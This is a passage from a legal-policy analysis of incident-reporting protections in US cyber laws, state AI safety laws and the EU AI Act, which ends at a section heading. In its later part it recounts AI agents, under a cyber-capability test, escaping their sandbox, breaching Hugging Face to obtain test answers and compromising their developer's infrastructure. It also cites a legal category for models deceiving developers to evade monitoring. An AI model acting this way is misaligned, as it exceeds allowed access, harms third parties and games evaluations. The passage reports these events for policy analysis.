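Cybersecurity statutes limit prosecutors, regulators, journalists and plaintiffs together, whereas aviation law deals with most of them separately. Congress developed this approach in three laws over twenty years. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies volunteer about weaknesses in power grids, hospitals and similar systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical warnings about attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report serious attacks and protects the reports.

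Congress wrote none of these laws for cases in which an AI agent queues the wrong dose and no attacker is involved. They are useful here mainly as models for an AI reporting law.

| | 2002 Act | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure | Signs of an attack, and defenses against it | Reports of serious cyber incidents and ransom payments |
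| Who receives it | Department of Homeland Security | Other companies or the government | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Duty to report | None | None | Within 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |
| FOIA and state records laws | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Regulators | No use outside the Act's purposes without consent | No use to regulate "lawful activities" | No use to regulate, with one exception |
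| Lawsuits | No direct use in civil suits without consent | No suit over sharing that follows the Act | No suit based solely on the report, which also stays out of evidence and discovery |
| Antitrust protection | None | Yes | None |
| Existing privileges | Submission does not waive them | Sharing with the federal government does not waive them | Submission does not waive them |
| Expiry date | None | December 11, 2026 | None |

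### Labeled information

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government wanted to know where privately owned infrastructure was vulnerable. Companies worried that anyone could use FOIA to obtain a list of their weak points.

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information*, a company's information is protected if the company submits it voluntarily with an express statement claiming protection. Officials can see from the statement which papers the company wants protected, and judges have less need to work out years later why someone wrote them, as they have had to do in patient-safety cases.

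State and local governments that receive the information from the department may not release it under their own records laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it "directly" in a civil suit without the company's written consent. The word "directly" seems to let a plaintiff follow up leads, and the Act has an independent-source rule for information obtained in other ways. The Act also allows use of the information in criminal investigations. A federal employee who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to a year.

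The 2002 Act also stops companies from hiding required records in a protected system, a tactic some hospitals later used. A submission under the Act does not satisfy any other duty to report, and information that the agency compels does not count as voluntary.

### Warnings between companies

Attackers often use the same method on many targets, so companies benefit from warning each other directly. The 2015 Act protects them when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of an attacker's new technique. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. A federal program automatically passes indicators between participants' computers (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

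The Act added two protections that the 2002 law lacked. Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving indicators as the Act prescribes, and competitors who exchange them do not violate antitrust law. A company that shares with the federal government is immune from lawsuits only if it uses an approved channel, usually the Department of Homeland Security's.

The other protections have gaps. The clause that preserves privileges covers only information given to the federal government, so a company that sends a competitor its lawyer's analysis of an attack could still waive the privilege. Regulators may not use the indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but they could argue that security practices that break a rule are not lawful. The Congressional Research Service lists court proceedings among the disclosures the Act prevents, but the Act's text exempts indicators from public-records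 laws and does not expressly bar discovery.

These gaps matter less for indicators than they would for safety reports, because an indicator seldom contains an admission. For example, the address of a malicious website does not show whether a manager ignored a warning about it.

### The wording of CIRCIA

CIRCIA's protections are in section 681e of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. The section first lists the purposes for which federal agencies may use a report, including cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting an offense that arises out of the reported incident. Congress presumably had the attackers in mind, but the wording does not rule out prosecuting the reporting company or its employees.

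A use restriction also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate a company or bring an enforcement action against it. This clause is stronger than the one in the 2015 Act because it does not contain the word "lawful". But a regulator can still act on the same facts if it learns them from another source, such as a customer's complaint or its own inspection.

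Under an exception to the restriction that companies could easily overlook, a regulator may use reports filed with CISA for enforcement if it expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rule by filing them. The exception prevents a company from satisfying its regulator with a document that the regulator cannot use, but a company that files once to save effort may give up protection that it would have kept by filing twice. The restriction also would not seem to cover a report that a company sends first to another federal agency, even though that agency must pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

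The FOIA clause cites Exemption 3 and also overrides state, tribal and local records laws, which avoids the gap that aviation law leaves when a federal agency shares a report with a state. Under a separate clause, submitting a report does not waive "any applicable privilege or protection provided by law". If a company includes part of its lawyer's memo in the report, it can still withhold the memo from a plaintiff. The clause preserves only privileges that already exist, so an ordinary engineering document does not become privileged when the company sends it to CISA.

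Section 681e also requires courts to dismiss a lawsuit that is "solely based" on the submission of a report. For example, a business partner could not sue a company merely for telling CISA about an attack that involved the partner's data, but customers could still sue over the poor security that let the attacker in.

The second step bars anyone from obtaining the report in discovery or using it in a proceeding before any federal, state or local court or regulator. The bar also covers other records created "for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". It does not affect the discovery of any other record.

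The bar expressly covers state courts, where a federal privilege might otherwise not apply. It also seems to protect the company's own copy, because it applies to the report wherever it is. The old census law protected only the government's copies. However, the bar is hard to reconcile with the permission to prosecute. The most likely reading is that prosecutors may use a report to find evidence but may not show it to a jury. A court could instead treat the permission as an exception to the bar.

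### Which breach documents stay discoverable

Suppose ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, shuts down the medication system at the hospital in the hypothetical case. A patient dies because of the resulting delay, and the family sues. The table applies CIRCIA's wording to the hospital's documents, assuming that the final rule covers the hospital.

| Document | Open to discovery? | Reason |
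|---|---|---|
| The report to CISA | No | The statute protects it by name |
| Drafts of that report | No | Staff wrote them only to prepare it |
| Emails about how to fill in CISA's form | No, if they discuss nothing else | They have the same single purpose |
| A network diagram attached to the report | The original, yes; the attached copy, probably not | Staff drew the original to run the network |
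| Server logs | Yes | The computers record them in normal operation |
| Staff chat from the night of the attack | Yes | Staff were trying to restore the system |
| The ransom note and replies to it | Yes | They belong to the negotiation |
| An earlier memo warning that the software needed a security update | Yes | It predates the attack |
| A security firm's analysis of the breach | Yes, unless another privilege applies | The hospital needs it to repair the system |
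| A timeline written for both CISA and the hospital's board | Probably yes | It has two purposes |
| The notice to patients under state law | Yes | A different law requires it |

Under these rules, the family can still use the earlier memo to prove that the hospital ignored a warning, so it loses little beyond a convenient summary of its case.

The protection does not cover the security firm's analysis, which is the document that best explains the breach. Having lawyers commission the analysis may not protect it either, as Capital One found. Hospitals' own safety analyses are better protected, because the Eleventh Circuit refused in *BayCare* to read a sole-purpose test into the Patient Safety Act.

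The sole-purpose test suits a law meant to give the government quick notice. A company seldom understands an attack fully after 72 hours, and CISA can warn others without knowing which manager postponed an update. The test would suit a law on AI near misses much less well. The engineer wrote the two pages to work out why the agent had skipped the pharmacist's approval, so under wording like CIRCIA's they would stay open to discovery even if the developer later copied every sentence into a protected report.

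### Protection for reports that companies must make

Congress first offered these protections to those who reported voluntarily. Unlike section 40123 in aviation law, CIRCIA gives the same protections to companies that are required to report. Section 681c of the U.S. Code also applies them to voluntary reports of other incidents and to extra details that a company volunteers in a required report. A company therefore doesn't have to work out which parts of its report the law required.

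Besides encouraging candor, protection for required reports may make companies less inclined to argue that an incident falls just below the reporting threshold.

Protection is easier to justify in cybersecurity than in AI safety, because a company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of someone else's crime, even if its security was poor. A developer that reports a dangerous error by its own AI agent, by contrast, may be the main party at fault.

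Section 681d deals with companies that fail to report:

1. If CISA's director has reason to believe that a company did not report an incident, the director may ask the company for information. The answer gets the same protection as a report.
2. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena.
3. If the company disobeys the subpoena, the attorney general may sue to enforce it, and a court may punish the company for contempt.
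4. If the answer to the subpoena suggests grounds for enforcement or prosecution, the director may give it to a regulator or the attorney general, who may use it for that purpose.

The threat of losing protection helps enforce the duty to report. But the sequence is lenient, because a company that hides an attack can wait for CISA's first request and still get full protection for its answer. Section 681d also sets no fine for missing the original deadline. A company that expects CISA never to find out therefore has a weak incentive to report, although it might still face penalties under other laws. Section 681d does not apply to state and local governments, so CISA could not use it to subpoena a county hospital.

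No company has to report under CIRCIA yet. The U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* sets the 72-hour limit, which starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but the duty to report takes effect only through a rule from CISA. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. Its next target was September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

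CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review around the start of October. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft was not public. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) says reviews can take up to 90 days, so a decision would come by about the end of December. The rule was still under review on November 10, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added more technical detail to its existing form. The rule will determine which companies and incidents the law covers, but it cannot remove the protections, because Congress put them in the statute.

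### A law that keeps expiring

Unlike the other two laws, the 2015 Act is weakened by a sunset clause, which ends its protections on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress did not renew them by the original date, September 30, 2025.

The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to CISA guidance cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The next extension ran to September 30, 2026. A temporary funding bill then extended them to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

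After a lapse, the Act no longer protects new sharing, though sharing remains legal and information that companies shared earlier stays protected. CIRCIA does not replace this protection, because it covers reports to the government and offers no antitrust protection for warnings between competitors.

Congress can make a renewal retroactive. During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced a bill that would have extended the liability protections back to cover the lapse. Retroactive protection helps companies that shared information despite the risk, but not companies that followed their lawyers' advice to wait, or others they might have warned.

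A dispute over social media speech is holding up a long renewal, and it has little to do with how companies share warnings. Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, will not support a long renewal without an amendment that bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul objects to past conduct by the agency CISA, and Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the 2015 Act, which has the same initials.

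The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defense bill, but the Senate's version has none. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the House provision, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The groups wrote that the speed at which defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The Trump administration's cyber officials have also asked for a straightforward extension.

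On December 7, in the week of the deadline, the White House told regulators to look for ways to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators can relax their own policies, but they cannot give companies immunity from private lawsuits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated December 8, would continue temporary government funding until March 19, 2027. Congress has used funding bills for each of the Act's short extensions.

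The lapses may have done less damage than the business groups fear. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He added that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. The alliance's members already had sharing arrangements and habits before the first lapse. Companies joining a new AI reporting system would not have these, so a lapse in its first years could do more harm.

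A required review would give Congress the same opportunity to reconsider the Act as an expiry date does, without ending the protections by default or letting one committee chairman hold them up over a different issue. When Congress passed the Act, critics worried about personal information reaching the government, and a fixed date forced lawmakers to return to that question. The Congressional Research Service notes that a short extension also gives them time to see how the Act works alongside newer laws.

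### Few court rulings

Courts have hardly tested these clauses. CIRCIA bars reports from being used as evidence or obtained in discovery, but no compulsory reports have been filed under it yet, and there are few published rulings on the two older laws.

*County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009) is one of the few cases on the 2002 Act. Santa Clara County, California, argued that the Act let it refuse a state public records request for its digital map of land parcels because it had submitted the map to the Department of Homeland Security. A state appeals court disagreed. It held that the Act restricts governments that receive protected information from the department, not a government that submitted its own. The ruling prevents an agency from hiding a public record by sending a copy to the department.

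The sole-purpose clause will probably cause the most disputes. Companies will have to explain in sworn statements why staff created each timeline or email, as hospitals do under the Patient Safety Act. Judges who read privileges strictly may find a second purpose in any document that reached an insurer or a board member. Until courts rule on the clause, a cautious company will have one person draft the CISA report separately and keep it short.

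## Whether the protections bring in reports, and what they cost

Every protection described so far depends on the prediction that people and companies will report more, and more frankly, if nobody can use the report against them. Judges have mostly accepted or rejected that prediction without data. Judge Buckley called it common sense in the nuclear case, while Judge Forester found it unconvincing when Comair made the argument about pilots. The evidence supports the prediction fairly well for individuals who fear punishment. There is much less evidence for companies that fear lawsuits, and an AI reporting law would deal mainly with companies.

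### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. Aircraft operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. Christensen (2007), who was the regulator's director of quality and analysis, recounts in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

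Air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet about losses of separation, when planes come closer together than the rules allow, because those responsible feared punishment. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television. Parliament then unanimously changed the law, and the new system began in August 2001.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, a person who reports an event within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching a report's confidentiality is an offense, and the freedom-of-information law no longer applies to the reports.

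The table shows what happened next. The controllers' figures come from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an industry guide, and the pilots' figure from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for an international conference.

| Type of report | Year before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
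| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation only | 15 | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports of operational events | Not given | Up by more than 75% |

The large increase in the first row is misleading because the two counts cover different types of event. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation. The new system also required controllers to report runway incursions, equipment failures and departures from procedure, and these made up most of the 980. Reports of losses of separation, the only type of event in both counts, roughly tripled.

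Immunity probably doesn't explain all of that increase either. The same law made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, also briefed its controllers at length, introduced electronic forms and created an investigation department that told people what had come of their reports. Nobody compared Denmark with a similar country that made the other changes without granting immunity.

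The increase in pilots' reports may be partly a recovery from an earlier drop. If they were still filing about half as many reports as in 1996 when the law changed, a 75 percent rise would have left the number below its 1996 level. But Christensen counted 20,722 new reports across Danish aviation by March 2007, or about 3,700 a year, so the increase was more than a brief response to a publicity campaign.

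The fall in reports after 1997 is in some ways better evidence than the rise after 2001, because Christensen mentions no new duty, form or campaign as reports fell, only the loss of confidentiality. But it is a single episode, and it concerned public disclosure, so it offers little evidence about how people respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

Report counts can also rise because people are making more mistakes. Reported errors by U.S. air traffic controllers rose by more than 50 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA attributed the increase mostly to new voluntary and automated reporting. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) that better reporting was only part of the explanation. The inspector general also found that controllers' reports to a non-punitive program pointed to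 more errors than the FAA's official count, which suggests that a protected channel picks up events that other channels miss.

### Whether people become franker

The number of reports is a poor guide to their contents. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) describes a two-year study of an unnamed organization with 1,400 employees, 400 of them in front-line jobs. At first, employees reported incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder or retraining. About six months into the study, the organization let employees report in confidence to a safety team of fellow operators instead.

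Employees had been quite willing to report their errors under the old system, because others would probably have reported them anyway. But they would admit to a simple error, accept the reprimand and say no more. One said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," and added that the manager had encouraged this. After the change, the organization received more reports, with more detail about why the errors had happened.

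Punishment made people's reports less useful, though it did not stop them from reporting. This is the closest evidence on whether the engineer in the hypothetical case would include the sentence about the March test.

In interviews, however, the employees said they reported more mainly because they could "make a difference", and that no longer fearing punishment mattered less. Colleagues who understood the work were asking the questions and acting on the answers. The study relied on interviews and documents from one organization, so it cannot separate the effect of confidentiality from that of good follow-up. The organization also changed its internal procedure but not its legal position.

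### Hospitals and the privilege

For *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals about the Patient Safety Act, and 474 answered. About 59 percent worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 83 percent called the legal protections very important in their decision to join, compared with 87 percent for learning from the organization's analysis and 94 percent for improving safety.

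The hospitals that stayed out gave these reasons:

| Factor in the decision not to join | Share of non-participating hospitals |
|---|---|
| The program duplicates other safety efforts | 97% |
| Workload | 87% |
| Uncertainty about the legal protections | Nearly 75% |
| Perceived lack of value | About 67% |
| Unfamiliarity with the program | 61% |

The privilege matters to hospitals, but it is one consideration among several. A hospital that saw the program as duplicate paperwork would not have joined even if the privilege had been perfectly clear. Among hospitals that had joined, 57 percent had trouble working out what the privilege covered. One patient safety organization told the inspector general that some Florida hospitals had refrained from reporting because courts there had challenged the protections.

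These figures are based on what hospitals said about their motives, and the inspector general did not verify the answers. The survey also measured membership, but the prediction is about reports, and a hospital can join while sending very few.

A follow-up, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), suggests that many reports never reach the national database that the Act created to combine data from all the patient safety organizations. The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, although one organization alone says it collects 500,000 a year. Only three of the 44 organizations that said they worked with hospitals sent anything to the database that year. Some hospitals feared that HHS would punish them for what they shared, even though its agencies cannot see identifiable reports. The organizations also had to convert their data into a standard format at their own expense,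 and they got little useful analysis in return.

Many harmful events are never reported. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had missed about half of the cases of harm among Medicare patients that the inspector general identified independently. Most of the hospitals in that sample worked with a patient safety organization. A legal privilege can't help with an event that staff didn't recognize or write down.

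### Companies under a legal shield

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies clearer legal protection than hospitals have, yet participation in its main program fell by more than half while that protection was fully in force. The program, Automated Indicator Sharing, lets computers exchange warnings about attacks. It had 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022, according to a 2024 audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, quoted in The Record. The inspector general also found that the number of warnings shared fell by 93 percent.

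The Washington Times (2024), citing the same audit, reports that the volume of warnings fell because one important federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns. Fear of liability therefore doesn't explain the drop. The inspector general also blamed CISA, which runs the program, for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. Under the same law, the number of participants from outside the federal government had grown 13 percent during 2019 and 2020 (DHS OIG, 2022).

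The legal protection stayed the same while sharing rose and then fell, so it cannot explain both changes. The figures show that legal protection isn't enough to sustain a program, but they don't show that companies would have shared as much without it. The business groups that want the Act renewed may still be right that sharing depends on legal certainty, but the audits did not test that claim.

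Environmental law is a closer comparison for an AI developer, because the company that reports is admitting its own violation. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy has waived or reduced civil penalties for companies that find a violation through their own audit and disclose it. They must normally correct the violation within 60 days, according to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* Some states have gone further and passed laws that give companies immunity or make their audit reports privileged.

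The EPA's own evidence for the policy is weak. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had already used the policy. The companies were generally pleased, but the EPA did not analyze why they had disclosed violations, and the survey could not show why other companies had not.

*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Jodi Short, 2008) used a large data set on the policy, assembled for the study, and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky) compared companies that disclosed with others that did not, in a case-control design, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement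 made disclosure more likely.

The two studies conflict on enforcement. Neither was an experiment, so companies that disclose may differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe, such as having a larger legal department. Still, the result on immunity is the best evidence here that companies respond to protection as individuals do. The result on enforcement also makes sense, since a company that doesn't expect to be caught gains little from a promise not to punish it. If that result holds for AI, a penalty waiver from an agency with no inspectors would attract few reports.

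A high count of disclosures can consist largely of minor matters. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined cases filed under the Audit Policy in 2004 and suggested that companies were not using it for significant violations because its terms were unfavorable to them. The policy also deals only with the government's penalties, so its record is little evidence of whether keeping an audit from plaintiffs would produce more disclosures.

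### What plaintiffs and patients lose

Individual lawsuits show how a privilege can hurt a plaintiff. The injured sailor in *Dowling* lost at trial without the safety committee's minutes, and Marietta Jones still may not read the Kentucky hospital's analysis of her fall. Claims about the total harm to plaintiffs are not based on measurements, and these cases don't show how many people lose a suit, or never bring one, because they can't get such a document.

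Defenders of privilege answer, as the Supreme Court did in *Jaffee*, that the plaintiff loses nothing because the document would not exist without protection. The 2019 hospital survey casts some doubt on this. Of the hospitals that had not joined the federal program, 82 percent said its functions duplicated their own internal safety work, so they were apparently doing that work without the program's privilege. State peer-review laws may have protected some of it. Still, where an organization would have written the same analysis anyway, the privilege deprives the plaintiff of evidence without any benefit.

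Uncertainty about a privilege can also keep useful reports out of the system. Most of the five patient safety organizations that HHS OIG interviewed in its 2025 review do not accept reports from patients, and a main concern was whether the law would protect those reports. Patients and their families sometimes notice harm that staff miss. Five interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but legislators could easily fix the cause by specifying in the statute who may submit a protected report.

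### Reporting in order to hide, and knowing without acting

Critics also fear that organizations will report wrongdoing so that nobody else can use the evidence. Experts at one patient advocacy group told the inspector general that hospitals may be reporting events to patient safety organizations solely to keep information about them from patients and families. The inspector general did not establish that this allegation was true. A related abuse is better documented. The health department's 2016 guidance described hospitals that kept state-required records only in their protected systems.

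Some reporting for self-protection is intended. In Denmark, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too, so self-interest produces a second account. The exclusions for gross negligence and substance abuse are meant to deny protection to the worst conduct. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in the foreword to the 2004 industry guide that aviation organizations judge only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. That was a general impression rather than a count, but if it is roughly right, immunity seldom protects someone who deserved punishment.

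The remaining drawback is that a regulator may learn of a violation and leave it unpunished. New Zealand's aviation authority did this deliberately. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the authority generally let its safety investigators share information with its enforcement staff only when someone had been reckless. People who had been careless could therefore escape punishment even though the authority knew what they had done.

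The authority defended this as the way to get reports, but complained that it did not go far enough. New Zealand's aviation statute still made carelessness an offense, and the authority believed that many people hesitated to report for that reason, regardless of what its officials promised. It offered no figures for either claim. The Southwest Airlines affair, in which an official who knew about missed inspections let the planes keep flying, is a better-documented warning.

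A regulator can act on a danger without punishing anyone. Danish employers may retrain a controller, restrict their duties or withdraw a certificate if a report reveals a lack of competence. The Danish regulator also used protected reports to investigate a rise in concern about runway incursions. It traced the rise mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and ran a safety campaign for pilots and managers. That approach works when the remedy is training or better information. If the hazard is a product that a company wants to keep selling, the regulator needs the power to order a correction, even when it has promised not to impose a fine.

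## What protects an AI developer that reports an incident today

If an AI developer reports a serious incident to California today, the state can refuse a journalist's request for the report. The developer gets almost no other protection. The state's attorney general may use the report against the developer, a plaintiff may demand it in discovery, and officials may pass it to prosecutors. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and leave most of the same gaps.

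### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). An event qualifies in any of four ways:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
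2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

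The near miss in the hypothetical case fits none of these, because the nurse caught the tenfold dose in time. The death eight months later might fit the third if the agent runs on a frontier model, although SB 53 does not define loss of control.

The table draws on SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and *Violations*, two sections of the amended RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois start date comes from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

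| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A designated state office | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
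| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Who else may get it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Limit on use by regulators or prosecutors | None | None | None |
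| Bar on discovery | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's public-records exemption covers only a "report of a critical safety incident submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". If the developer volunteered the engineer's two pages about the near miss, a journalist could argue that the exemption does not apply because they do not describe a critical safety incident. A 24-hour warning to the police would not be covered, because the developer would not have submitted it to that office. Other exemptions might apply to both documents, but the developer could not count on them.

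The exemption also may not protect copies held elsewhere. SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act, so a copy sent to a federal agency would come under FOIA, and the agency would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. New York's law goes further by making any report that its office passes to another governmental entity "exempt from disclosure under article six of the public officers law", the state's records law. However, New York cannot override FOIA.

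### Regulators, plaintiffs and prosecutors

In all three states, the attorney general sues to collect the penalties. Illinois developers must send their reports directly to the attorney general, and New York's office has to consider passing reports on. California's attorney general may send incident reports to other agencies, which implies access to them. None of the three reporting sections contains a use restriction like the one in CIRCIA, the federal cyber-reporting law.

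SB 53 also preserves every other legal claim. Its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the Illinois law uses the same words. The New York and Illinois laws also state that they create no private right of action, so nobody can sue a developer merely for breaking the reporting rules. The dead patient's family could still sue for negligence and demand the report in discovery.

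California's Evidence Code gives public bodies a qualified privilege for official information they acquire in confidence, which the Office of Emergency Services might use to resist a subpoena. But that privilege belongs to the agency and would not cover the developer's own copy. SB 53 also has no clause preserving existing privileges, so a developer that included its lawyer's memo in a report would risk waiving privilege over the memo.

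The report need only give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons the incident qualifies. Giving those reasons creates the most legal risk for the developer. To report the patient's death under the third category, the developer would have to explain why it believed that it had lost control of the agent and that this had caused the death. The family would need to prove something very similar in court. A developer with a good lawyer might therefore decide that the agent had malfunctioned without anyone losing control of it, and report nothing.

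The form has no question about the March test, so a developer could meet its duty with a few careful sentences and leave out the part of the engineer's account that would help others most. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a short report isn't necessarily misleading.

The engineer has somewhat better protection than the company. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a fault that endangers one patient at a time is unlikely to meet the catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the engineer would probably have to rely on California's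 general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

California's emergency office must publish anonymized totals each year, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, there is no official count to show whether developers are reporting at all.

### Europe's confidentiality rule

The EU AI Act has two main duties to report incidents. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, which can include AI in medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed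 the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the Article 73 duty seems unlikely to matter in practice before December 2027.

Article 78 requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, with particular care for trade secrets and source code. Article 78(5) lets them share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena hope the United States will sign one.

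Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of secrecy but does not give the developer immunity. The AI Office can use a report to investigate the company that sent it, and any duty to provide information under national criminal law still applies. The article binds the authorities and others who apply the Act, so an American court could still order a developer to produce its own copy of the report. EU Regulation 376/2014 gives people in aviation much more protection.

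### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) quotes a statement in which Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

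Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own agents. OpenAI published a longer report on August 26, in which it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, argued that OpenAI may have had no duty under state law to report any of this. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth has several conditions, and they found each of them uncertain:

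- **Deception.** The agents got around restrictions and used stolen information, but the public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it. They may simply have used every available means to finish the task.
- **The testing exception.** OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled setting. It apparently did not design it to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception arguably does not apply.
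- **Increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Only California's law was in force at the time, so the dispute concerns SB 53. The argument is plausible on the facts known in July, but the last condition is debatable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both on a small scale. A regulator and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether that is evidence of a materially higher risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't settle such questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

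A report to California would have given OpenAI little protection. The state could have refused public-records requests for the report if the breach qualified as a critical safety incident, but otherwise it is doubtful that this exemption from disclosure would have applied. Either way, Hugging Face could have sought the report in a lawsuit, and the attorney general could have used it. The public would not have learned much from the report, since the form covers far less than OpenAI published voluntarily.

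### California's suit against OpenAI

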